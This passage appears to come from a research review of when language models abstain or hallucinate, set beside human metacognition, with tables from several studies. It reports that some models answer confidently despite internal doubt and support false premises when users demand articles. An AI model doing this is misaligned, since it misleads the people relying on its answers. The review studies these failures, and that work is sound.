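| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalized score, no check | Penalized score, with check |
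|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalized score. Explaining the scoring helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, the explanation alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they can adjust something like a criterion when a prompt gives them a reason to.

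They did not adjust it enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, and would have done better to abstain on every question. If a model gets C questions right and E wrong, a negative score means that C < kE, which is the same as

C / (C + E) < k / (1 + k)

So fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. They may have been overconfident or applied the stated threshold poorly.

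Pretraining creates some of the pressure to answer. A base model that has not learned someone's birthday can represent its uncertainty by spreading probability over many dates, but it still has to pick one to complete "was born on". Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a calibrated base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes examples of abstention.

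Incentives can explain why developers produce models that guess, but not how a model decides to answer a particular question. The SimpleQA experiment changed the prompts and scoring but not the training, so it is only indirect evidence that scoring rules have made models more likely to hallucinate.

### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues looked for this decision inside ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They describe hallucination on unanswerable questions as a failure of control, in which a model has signs that it can't answer but answers anyway.

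They measured each model's preference just before it produced the first token of its reply. Some tokens tend to begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence". Nguyen and colleagues collected these from models' replies to 1,000 other unanswerable questions and checked them by hand. They treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = z(top answering token) − z(top abstaining token)

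where z is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which made its top answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its top abstaining token.

Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ contains questions with no definitive answer. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about passages, some of which lack the answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, and the unanswerable versions omit one of those documents. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do.

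The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable inputs with a mean AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. Yet it favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable inputs, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

These figures do not by themselves show that the models ignored a signal. If the margins for answerable and unanswerable inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.81 means that their averages are √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.81), or about 1.24, standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between those averages would misclassify Φ(−0.62), or about 27%, of each kind of input. So even a well-placed threshold would produce about as many false commitments as Nguyen and colleagues observed.

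On the held-out half of the questions, the models answered 29.6% of unanswerable inputs and abstained on 32.0% of answerable ones, so they did not lean heavily towards answering. Raising the criterion for answering would mostly have exchanged the first kind of error for the second. To show that the models had information they failed to use, Nguyen and colleagues needed to find information that the margin did not contain.

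### Components that favour answering or abstaining

The margin is approximately a sum of separate contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks. Nguyen and colleagues used a method called gating to find the ones that matter most:

1. Attach a gate to each component that can scale its output from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), leaving the model's weights unchanged.
2. Train the gates to raise the margin on answerable inputs and lower it on unanswerable ones.
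3. Continue training with an added pressure that pushes every gate open. A component whose gate stays closed counts as abstention-promoting.
4. Repeat from step 2 with a pressure that pushes every gate closed. A component whose gate stays open counts as commitment-promoting.

The paper calls the components that passed either test the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the circuit's components were feed-forward networks.

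Components that promoted answering tended to come earlier. Over the first 80% of the layers, the contributions added up in favour of answering, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model correctly abstained, the total then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too late to change the outcome. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the chat format itself promotes declining to answer.

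The running total counts only each component's direct effect on the output scores. If an early component detects an unfamiliar name and changes what later heads do, the total leaves out that indirect effect. The late fall therefore shows where the decision to abstain reaches the output, but the model may have represented its ignorance much earlier.

Nguyen and colleagues next removed each group of components. Removing the abstention-promoting ones changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, but AUROC fell by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting ones also made the models answer more often, although it might be expected to make them abstain more. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components.

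The second result is less surprising given how gating assigns the labels. A component could add nothing to the margin on answerable inputs and −3 on unanswerable ones. It would only push towards abstention, but it would help separate the two kinds of input, so training would keep its gate open and the method would label it commitment-promoting. The paper acknowledges that the labels reflect the difference between a component's contributions to the two kinds of input, not whether it favours answering overall.

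In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the commitment-promoting group seems to do much of the monitoring, because removing it makes the ranking much worse. The abstention-promoting group acts more like a criterion, because removing it makes the models answer more but barely affects the ranking. This division of roles fits the results better than a contest between an early urge to answer and a late correction.

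Amplifying the components gives the paper's labels more support. At up to three times their normal strength, they had these effects:

| Components amplified | False abstention | False commitment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

So overall, each group pushes in the direction its name suggests. But both changes reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, as moving a criterion would.

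Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to ten times their normal strength nearly eliminated false abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones even a thousand times did not eliminate false commitment. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention signals are too weak to guarantee abstention on their own. But their measure counts any token outside the abstention list as an answer. Extreme amplification can easily break a model, and the nonsense a broken model produces would count as answers, so the results at moderate strengths are more informative.

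### Information the model does not use

The best evidence that the models had unused information comes from a small neural network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to decide when to abstain. It took the separate contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components and summary statistics such as their mean, and estimated the probability that the input was answerable.

| Test questions | Model's own margin | Trained classifier |
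|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of the decision | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| False abstention | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| False commitment | 29.6% | about 25% |

The classifier raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Summing the contributions evidently discards information that a classifier can recover from the individual values. A logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on complicated interactions between components. A classifier trained on random components outside the circuit was barely more accurate than the margin, averaging 69.4%.

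The last figure in the table, the classifier's false commitment rate of about 24.5%, is calculated. The margin's accuracy equals one minus the average of its two error rates, which implies equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The classifier's accuracy is 81.4%, so its two error rates must average 18.6%. Since its false abstention rate is 12.7%, its false commitment rate must be about 24.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering questions the model would have needlessly declined. The classifier still failed to flag about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, although a stricter threshold would flag more of them.

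The comparison also favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmarks. On two benchmarks it had not seen, HotpotQA and SelfAware, its average advantage over the margin fell to 6.9 points. A fairer comparison is with HaMI, an existing detector trained on the same examples but using the models' full activations. HaMI averaged 79.2% on the original benchmarks. Choosing circuit components added only about 2 points to that, so the unused information, though real, is not confined to the circuit.

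The study covers only unanswerable inputs, such as questions about a passage that lacks the answer. It does not address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a model falsely believes that Sydney is Australia's capital. In that case the model has an answer available, and the experiments do not show that the circuit would respond.

### Predicting a refusal and predicting an error

A model's activations can clearly indicate that it is about to decline without indicating whether its answer would be right. Kazei trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B just before it replied, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording, topic and intended difficulty. The probes were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at distinguishing questions the model would decline from those it would answer wrongly.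 They were only 2.4 points more accurate at distinguishing right answers from all other replies, a difference within the variation between test runs.

Kazei argues that declining is something the model does, so its activations must encode the decision by the time it starts to reply. But the model need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

Kazei then changed the activations along the refusal direction in groups of 30 questions. Pushing towards refusal made 97% of the replies to questions the model had answered wrongly open like a refusal, typically with "As", but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such an opening, without changing its activations, had much the same result. The direction therefore seems to control the first words of the reply more than the model's assessment of what it knows.

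Pushing the other way turned 77% of the 30 refusals into wrong answers and left 17% as refusals, so at most two became correct answers. The model still got 93% of the questions it had originally answered correctly right. Kazei concludes that suppressing a refusal does not reveal hidden knowledge. But every question the model had declined was about events after its training data ended, so there was little knowledge to reveal. The result might be different for rare words like "unilateralism", which models can often produce once they have the first letter.

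The strength of the correctness signal varies between models. On two other sets of factual questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the question's features did. On one of those sets, the probe's advantage for Qwen3-1.7B was 4.4 points. The advantage was only slightly larger, at 5.8 points, for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size probably doesn't explain the gap with Llama. Tying refusals more closely to the correctness signal might help in Llama, but Qwen may have little signal to use.

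### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Models often word knowledge refusals and safety refusals similarly. If the two share machinery, a change intended to affect one could affect the other.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, the first question might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, and the second for that of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two are similar questions that the model should answer. They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they averaged the difference in activations between the questions the model should refuse and their answerable counterparts.

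The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they matched best, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This sounds like more overlap than it is. If the cosine similarity is c, that component is

√((1 + c) / 2)

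which is 0.71 even for two unrelated directions. The cosine is the more useful figure, and it still shows substantial overlap.

A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and the last few layers then specify the reason. On this view, safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism. Alternatively, the probe trained on knowledge refusals may have mostly learned to detect fictional names, which would not help it detect safety refusals.

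Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B, where their directions for missing knowledge and for safety had a cosine similarity of 0.19. That is well above what random directions would produce in 2,560 dimensions, but far below 0.70.

The choice of questions may account for much of the difference. Son and colleagues kept only sets of four questions in which all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two. Their directions therefore include whatever accompanies any imminent refusal. Itai and colleagues kept their questions about fictional names whether or not the model abstained, so their knowledge direction may reflect the fictional name more than the refusal. The studies also used different models, and Son and colleagues report the layer with the greatest similarity, whereas Itai and colleagues compared the layers where each direction had the most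 effect on behaviour.

Even a small overlap can affect behaviour. The knowledge direction affects safety refusals, and Itai and colleagues found that the safety direction also affects knowledge refusals. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave an uncertain answer when asked who played a nonexistent film character. After a change along the safety direction, it confidently named a made-up actress. Changes along a third direction, for ambiguous questions, affected knowledge refusals but not safety refusals.

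These results came from deliberately changing activations, mainly in one small model, so they do not establish how strongly ordinary training would link the two. Son and colleagues saw a sign of such a link when they trained models on both kinds of refusal. Training on knowledge refusals first and safety refusals second worked well, but the reverse order made the models much worse at answering questions whose answers they should have known. A developer trying to reduce unnecessary "I don't know" replies should therefore check that safety refusals have not weakened, and one who strengthens safety refusals should check that the model still answers what it knows.

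## Where the comparison between people and models breaks down

### Time

A person who doesn't recognize a name can stop searching memory at once, but a language model runs every layer for each token, whatever the name is. An "early" signal in a model is therefore just one that appears in an early layer.

People also use speed to judge what they know. They are more confident in answers that come quickly, and less confident in slow "don't know" replies than in fast ones. A forward pass takes as long for a hard question as for an easy one of the same length, so a model can't use speed this way. It might use something similar, such as how many layers it takes for one answer to become more likely than the others, but researchers would have to show that later layers detect this.

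Written reasoning gives a model more choice, since it can write ten words or several thousand before it answers. Yet *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the chat models they came from. It also tested one model with its reasoning capped at various lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model solved more maths problems, but on problems with missing information, its abstention stayed about the same in one set and got worse in another.

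The models' reasoning often expressed doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal sign that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. So extra reasoning can reveal a reason to abstain without making the model do so. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly. If they are right, different training could fix the problem, and this difference between models and people is not permanent.

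### Silence

A person who doesn't know an answer can stay silent, but a pretrained model has to select a next token. "I don't know" is therefore one possible continuation among many, and often an unlikely one, because people seldom publish text just to say that they don't know a fact such as somebody's birthday.

Models therefore learn much of their abstention in fine-tuning, and learn it unevenly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of fine-tuning. The first stage trains on example conversations, the second on people's preferences between replies, and the third on tasks whose answers a program can check. For most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention tended to improve over the first two stages and fell in the third. For questions with missing context, it dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because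 the example conversations included few such questions.

Models can also start abstaining more without learning when to do it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, using prompts that stated how confident they should be before answering. An extra line in the prompt made the models abstain more often, but they still did not follow the stated threshold. Abstentions were also hard to count. For one model, a grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, whereas a rule that looked for explicit declarations counted 1%.

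This difference between models and people is partly in how they express ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues found features in base models that respond to unknown names, so a model can represent that it does not know something before fine-tuning teaches it to say so. People also have to learn when to admit ignorance, and they feel pressure to answer in conversation.

### What familiarity records

People who find a name familiar can often remember where they came across it, such as in a newspaper last week or in a conversation with a friend. A model's familiarity signal reflects patterns across its training text, and the model normally has no separate record of when or where it was exposed to a name.

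People and models may respond differently to misspelled names. "Michael Joordan" activates an unknown-name feature in Gemma, while a person would probably ignore the extra letter and think of the basketball player. But this is one hand-picked example, and we can't tell from an active feature whether the model would still answer correctly. Researchers could change one, two or three letters in many famous names and compare at what point people and models stop recognizing them.

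The form of an invented name also carries information. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, had two chat models complete sentences about made-up people. ChatGPT used feminine pronouns 71% of the time for names that ended in a vowel, such as Pelcra, and 25% of the time for names that ended in a consonant, such as Pelcrad. For Vicuna, an open model, the figures were 40% and 2%. English speakers make the same kind of guess. A probe that distinguishes invented names from real ones may therefore be responding to the names' form rather than to the model's lack of exposure to them.

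Recent events cause a different problem because a model may have learned an answer that used to be right. *AbstentionBench* includes questions whose answers have changed since the model's training data ended. The names are familiar and the model can recall the old answer, so neither familiarity nor ease of recall shows that the answer is outdated. Models that were more accurate on the other questions in this set tended to abstain less on the outdated ones. A person returning from six months at sea would have equally outdated knowledge, but would remember having been away.

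Liu and colleagues describe work by Cash and colleagues in which models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence based on their past performance.

A model without personal memories could still reason "I would know this if it were true", because the inference needs only an estimate of r, the probability of knowing the fact if it were true. Gentner and Collins's students estimated this for people they had only read about. A model could learn that newspapers always report Nobel Prizes and, knowing of no prize for a famous actor, conclude that the actor has never won one.

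The model would also have to allow for events after its training data ended. With the figures used earlier (p = 0.5 and r = 0.95), finding nothing leaves about a 5% chance that the claim is true. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the event, if it happened, came too late for the training data. Then r falls to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the probability is

0.335 / (0.335 + 1) ≈ 25%

A model that did not account for its cutoff would give the claim a 5% chance of being true, about a fifth of what it should be.

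Researchers could test whether models reason this way by inventing events that involve equally familiar people, including some events that newspapers would certainly have reported and some that they would not. A model that makes the inference should reject the first kind as false and answer "I don't know" to the second.

### Ignorance behind familiar words

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Every term in the question is familiar and an answer comes to mind at once, so neither cue familiarity nor accessibility gives people a reason to hesitate.

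*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on the Moses illusion that Erickson and Mattson began. In their first study, people knew that some questions might be faulty, but still answered 52% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. When the wrong name came at the start of a statement that people had to judge true or false, the rate was about 27%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

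Reder and colleagues explain the illusion by partial matching, in which people compare a question with what is in memory and accept a close enough match. Partial matching could also explain why people in Reder and Ritter's experiment claimed to remember 25 × 39 after practising 25 + 39. Alternatively, people may notice the mistake but overlook it out of politeness, because listeners normally assume that a question has an answer.

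Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this by including "can't say" among the options for every question. In their first experiment, 98 students still fell for the illusion on an average of 9.7 out of 20 faulty questions, and chose "can't say" on 7.9. In their second, with 200 people online, the illusion rate was 54% overall and 52% on the questions where people later showed they knew the relevant fact. Lack of effort doesn't explain much either. When students in a third experiment gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 for each wrong one, they fell for 8.1 faulty questions on average, compared with 9.6 without the payments.

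*The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) tested how reliably people can identify their own uncertainty. In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half of the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others could also say they were unsure, and had to be 100% sure to give a definite answer. If people can tell which statements they are unsure about, the extra option should make their definite answers more consistent between the two sessions.

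| Type of statement | Consistency with two options | Consistency with "unsure" option |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit | 82% | 81% |
| Events in the student's own life | 88% | 86% |

The option helped only with general knowledge. Students who were unsure about a general-knowledge statement were unsure again a week later about 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other two types of statement.

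Some of the gain could come from how Hampton and colleagues calculated consistency. They counted "100% true" as consistent if a student chose it both times or neither time. If a student chose it at random with probability p, the expected consistency would be

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 68% when p is 0.2. An "unsure" option makes definite answers rarer, so consistency can rise even if students have no insight into their own uncertainty. In another experiment, with 44 students and new statements, the option again helped with general knowledge but not with moral beliefs or aspirations. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often students chose each answer.

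Hampton and colleagues explain the results using Glucksberg and McCloskey's distinction between fast and slow "don't know" replies. If people have no information about a fact, they will still have none next week. But they always have some information about olives and fruit, and may weigh it differently from week to week.

Questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details resemble the olive question, because people can find plenty of relevant information in memory. A check for unfamiliar names would not catch them.

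### How models handle such questions

One question in *AbstentionBench* asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that covered unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows, and abstained almost perfectly on one set of these. On one set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have.

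The good results show that familiar words don't always stop a model from recognizing that it doesn't know the answer. A model can learn that certain kinds of question, such as who will win a future election, have no known answer. Noticing that the dog's weight is missing is harder, because the model has to work out what the calculation needs. Across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how well they abstained.

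Newer models still miss many false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into prompts ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. The table shows how often models disagreed with false claims.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
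| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% |

Reasoning helped every model here, but it generally hurt in *AbstentionBench*. One likely reason is that a model can catch a false claim by recalling the truth, but recall cannot supply the dog's weight. The comparisons also differ, because Sathyanathan and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning within the same model, while the 24% drop in *AbstentionBench* came from comparing models with different training.

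Even with reasoning, models failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims when the user demanded an article with evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims, and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning behind 57% of those responses.

Models vary greatly in how often they object to a faulty question. Arena, a website that compares models, reports results on 100 nonsense questions made from real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. This range suggests that training matters a great deal. However, a model that objected to every question would get full marks on this test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges.

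*RPCBench* (2026) avoids the first problem by pairing each flawed request for a recommendation with a sound version of it. Across 400 pairs, 11 models objected to 49% of the flawed requests and 0.55% of the sound ones. People were similarly reluctant to object in Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, rejecting about a third of the faulty questions and 2% of the sound ones.

The models raise very few false alarms, which suggests that they could object more often without rejecting many sound requests. If evidence of a flaw is normally distributed with the same spread for flawed and sound requests, the two rates in *RPCBench* imply that the averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would then catch about 90% of flawed requests and reject about 10% of sound ones. But if half the flaws produce no evidence in the model, lowering the threshold would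 not help detect them.

### What similar errors can show

Cai and colleagues used 54 trivia questions to test two chat models for the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question without noticing that it contains a wrong word. One question asked, "In which comic strip is Snoopy a black and white cat?", although Snoopy is a dog, and another version replaced "cat" with "mouse". People are more likely to miss the error when the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one. ChatGPT showed the same pattern, reporting 13% of the close errors and 17% of the distant ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded questions that earlier papers had used as examples. ChatGPT also missed more than 80% of both kinds of error, so it may just have been poor at noticing errors.

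*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-3 similar questions, such as where whales have their gills, and found human-like biases that had disappeared in GPT-4. Later models still accept many false premises, so doing well on famous kinds of trick question doesn't mean that a model generally checks premises. Agreement with people on one illusion also doesn't predict agreement on another. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) found that models matched human errors better on an illusion that depends on grammatical structure than on two that depend on meaning. One of those two is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds acceptable until one tries to work out what it means.

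*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model that fails to abstain has answered a different question from the one the user asked. This is also a good description of the Moses illusion, in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", as if the question were about Noah. But the causes may differ. People may accept a partial match in memory, while a model may produce "two" because that word often follows "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" in its training text.

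A better test would check whether the same changes reduce the error in both people and models. Researchers could write new questions, move the wrong name to the start of the sentence, and replace it with names less and less similar to the right one. If people's and models' error rates changed in the same way, a common explanation would be more plausible. Researchers could then check whether the model's vector for "Moses" moves towards its vector for "Noah" as the model processes the sentence.

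Borrowed terms can make models seem more like people than they are. "Semantic illusion" is another name for errors like the Moses illusion. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any confident error that a model can correct when researchers reword the question or change how the model selects its tokens, even if the question has no false premise. Kim and colleagues say that models work through fundamentally different mechanisms from people.

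Their definition serves a different purpose, which is to separate knowledge a model can access from knowledge it lacks or can't access. But because one right answer is enough, a lucky guess can count as knowledge. If guesses are independent, a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer across ten wordings, the number Kim and colleagues recommend.

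The experiments behind the comparison also differ. Priming gives a person an ordinary experience, which affects their judgment through perception and memory. Steering bypasses the model's input and changes its activations directly, often with unnaturally large vectors. A closer equivalent would be stimulating or silencing part of the brain, as Miyamoto and colleagues did with macaques.

Adding text to the prompt is closer to priming. Cai and colleagues gave models sentences containing ambiguous words, such as one about a man who accepted a "post" in an accountancy firm, and later asked for associations with those words. ChatGPT's associations fitted the earlier meaning 53% of the time, compared with 38% when the sentence had used a synonym such as "job" and 33% with no earlier sentence. People show a similar effect, but they have to rely on memory, whereas a model can still attend to the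 earlier sentence. Researchers could reproduce a prime that is no longer in view by briefly training the model on the sentence and then testing it without the sentence in the prompt.

None of this shows whether a model feels anything when it fails to recall a name. Models learn from text in which people describe such feelings, so they can produce similar descriptions without having the experience. Liu and colleagues mention the stronger view that apparent metacognition in models is only a by-product of copying patterns from training data. But imitation could still produce a working mechanism, because a model that imitates someone who admits ignorance at the right times needs some way to tell when it lacks an answer.

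*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns against concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks a cognitive capacity, because people make predictable mistakes too. In the Moses illusion, for example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two" even though they know the Ark was Noah's. A model that accepts a false premise may also have the knowledge it needed to reject it.

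## Training and combining signals for reliable abstention

To make a model abstain more reliably, developers can train it to judge its own knowledge better, or add separate checks that filter its answers before they reach the user. Training is complicated because a model can learn a fact without updating its judgment of whether it knows it. People may not have this problem. On Koriat's account, someone who learns a fact should feel more confident about it without practising the judgment, because the answer now comes to mind more easily.

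### New facts and old judgments

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* measured this drift by fine-tuning seven open models on trivia answers, then comparing each model's yes-or-no answerability score with its answers to other trivia questions. A further experiment trained models on the new facts and then on judging answerability.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgment training too |
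|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All seven models became more accurate, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. Most of these declines were small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. The two smallest models' judgments were close to chance from the start, so they could not get much worse. Only Qwen2.5-3B lost most of its ability to judge what it could answer.

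The models also drifted in different directions. Qwen2.5-7B became more cautious. Among the questions it answered correctly, the share it judged itself unable to answer correctly rose by 19 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B became more confident. Among the questions it answered incorrectly, the share it judged itself able to answer correctly rose by 11 points. A developer therefore can't correct the drift by making every updated model slightly more reluctant to answer.

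### Training the judgment to keep up

The paper's remedy for Qwen2.5-7B uses separate sets of added weights for knowledge and for judgment, and trains them in three steps:

1. **Correct only the wrong words.** The model writes 32 responses to each of 5,000 questions. If a response names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the researchers replace her name with Jane Austen's and leave the rest as the model wrote it. They train the model only on the words of the answer, to disturb it as little as possible, and save copies as it learns.
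2. **Train the judgment on every saved copy.** The researchers ask each copy whether it can answer each question, and label the question by whether that copy gets it right. The same question can be a "no" for an early copy and a "yes" for a later one, so the judgment weights can't succeed by memorizing one label per question.
3. **Reward the judgment and the answer together.** The model writes some brief reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't.

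The rewards in the third step imply a criterion for answering. A "yes" followed by a right answer earns 2 points, and a "yes" followed by a wrong answer to a question beyond the model's knowledge loses 2. A "no" earns 0.5 if the model could not have answered and gives an acceptable explanation, but loses 1 if it could have answered. Let p be the chance that the question is within its knowledge, and suppose that it answers all such questions correctly and explains every "no" acceptably. Then "yes" pays better when

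2p − 2(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p) − p

which is true when p is above about 45%. The rewards therefore encourage the model to answer some questions that it is more likely to get wrong than right. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 2 points to 6 would move the criterion to about 68%.

These are the results on 1,000 trivia questions that the researchers kept out of training:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrong answers judged answerable | Right answers judged unanswerable |
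|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67% | 0.69 | 68% | 12% |
| After step 1 | 68% | 0.60 | 60% | 28% |
| After step 2 | 70% | 0.77 | 48% | 19% |
| After step 3 | 69% | 0.81 | 43% | 18% |

If the final model abstained whenever it judged a question unanswerable, it would answer about 70% of the questions and get 81% of those right. Under the same rule, the original model would answer 81% of the questions and get 72% of those it answered right. This is a useful improvement, but the final model would still answer 43% of the questions it would get wrong.

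Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 5,000 questions reduced AUROC to 0.52. It also cut accuracy on the held-out questions from 67% to 55%, although similar training had raised accuracy in the seven-model experiment. The method's advantage in this comparison is therefore partly due to how unusually damaging this fine-tuning run was. Three more runs of ordinary fine-tuning, with slightly different settings, had an average AUROC of 0.63. Step 1 gives a cleaner measure of drift because AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.60 while accuracy held steady.

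The full method only matched the 0.81 that EliCal reached on the original Qwen2.5-7B, before the model had learned anything new. EliCal is a set of added weights that other researchers trained to elicit and calibrate confidence, and it lowered accuracy from 67% to 62%. After step 1, an EliCal-style estimator reached only 0.62, but it had received much less training than the released version. The argument for the three-step method is therefore that it preserves good judgment through an update, but the evidence that EliCal could not do the same is weak.

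The researchers taught the model three batches of facts in turn. They trained one set of judgment weights only after the first batch and retrained another after every batch.

| After batch | AUROC, left alone | AUROC, retrained | Wrong answers judged answerable, left alone | Wrong answers judged answerable, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 69% | 20% |
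| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 75% | 20% |

The unchanged weights ranked questions only slightly worse, but the share of wrong answers that passed the threshold rose from 46% to 75%. Most of the problem was the threshold, so a developer might correct much of it by choosing a new threshold on a few hundred fresh questions. The paper did not test this easier fix.

The training also does not work for every dataset or model. Repeating the whole procedure on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, raised AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65. Two older Llama 2 models stayed at 0.50 even after direct training on the judgment.

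The third step also makes it harder to adjust how strict the model is. In tests on Qwen3-8B, it pushed nearly all the scores to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changed which questions the model answered. After the second step, a stricter threshold still gave fewer but more accurate answers. A developer who wants one model to be stricter in some settings than in others would do better to stop at the second step.

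### Rewarding answers and self-reports together

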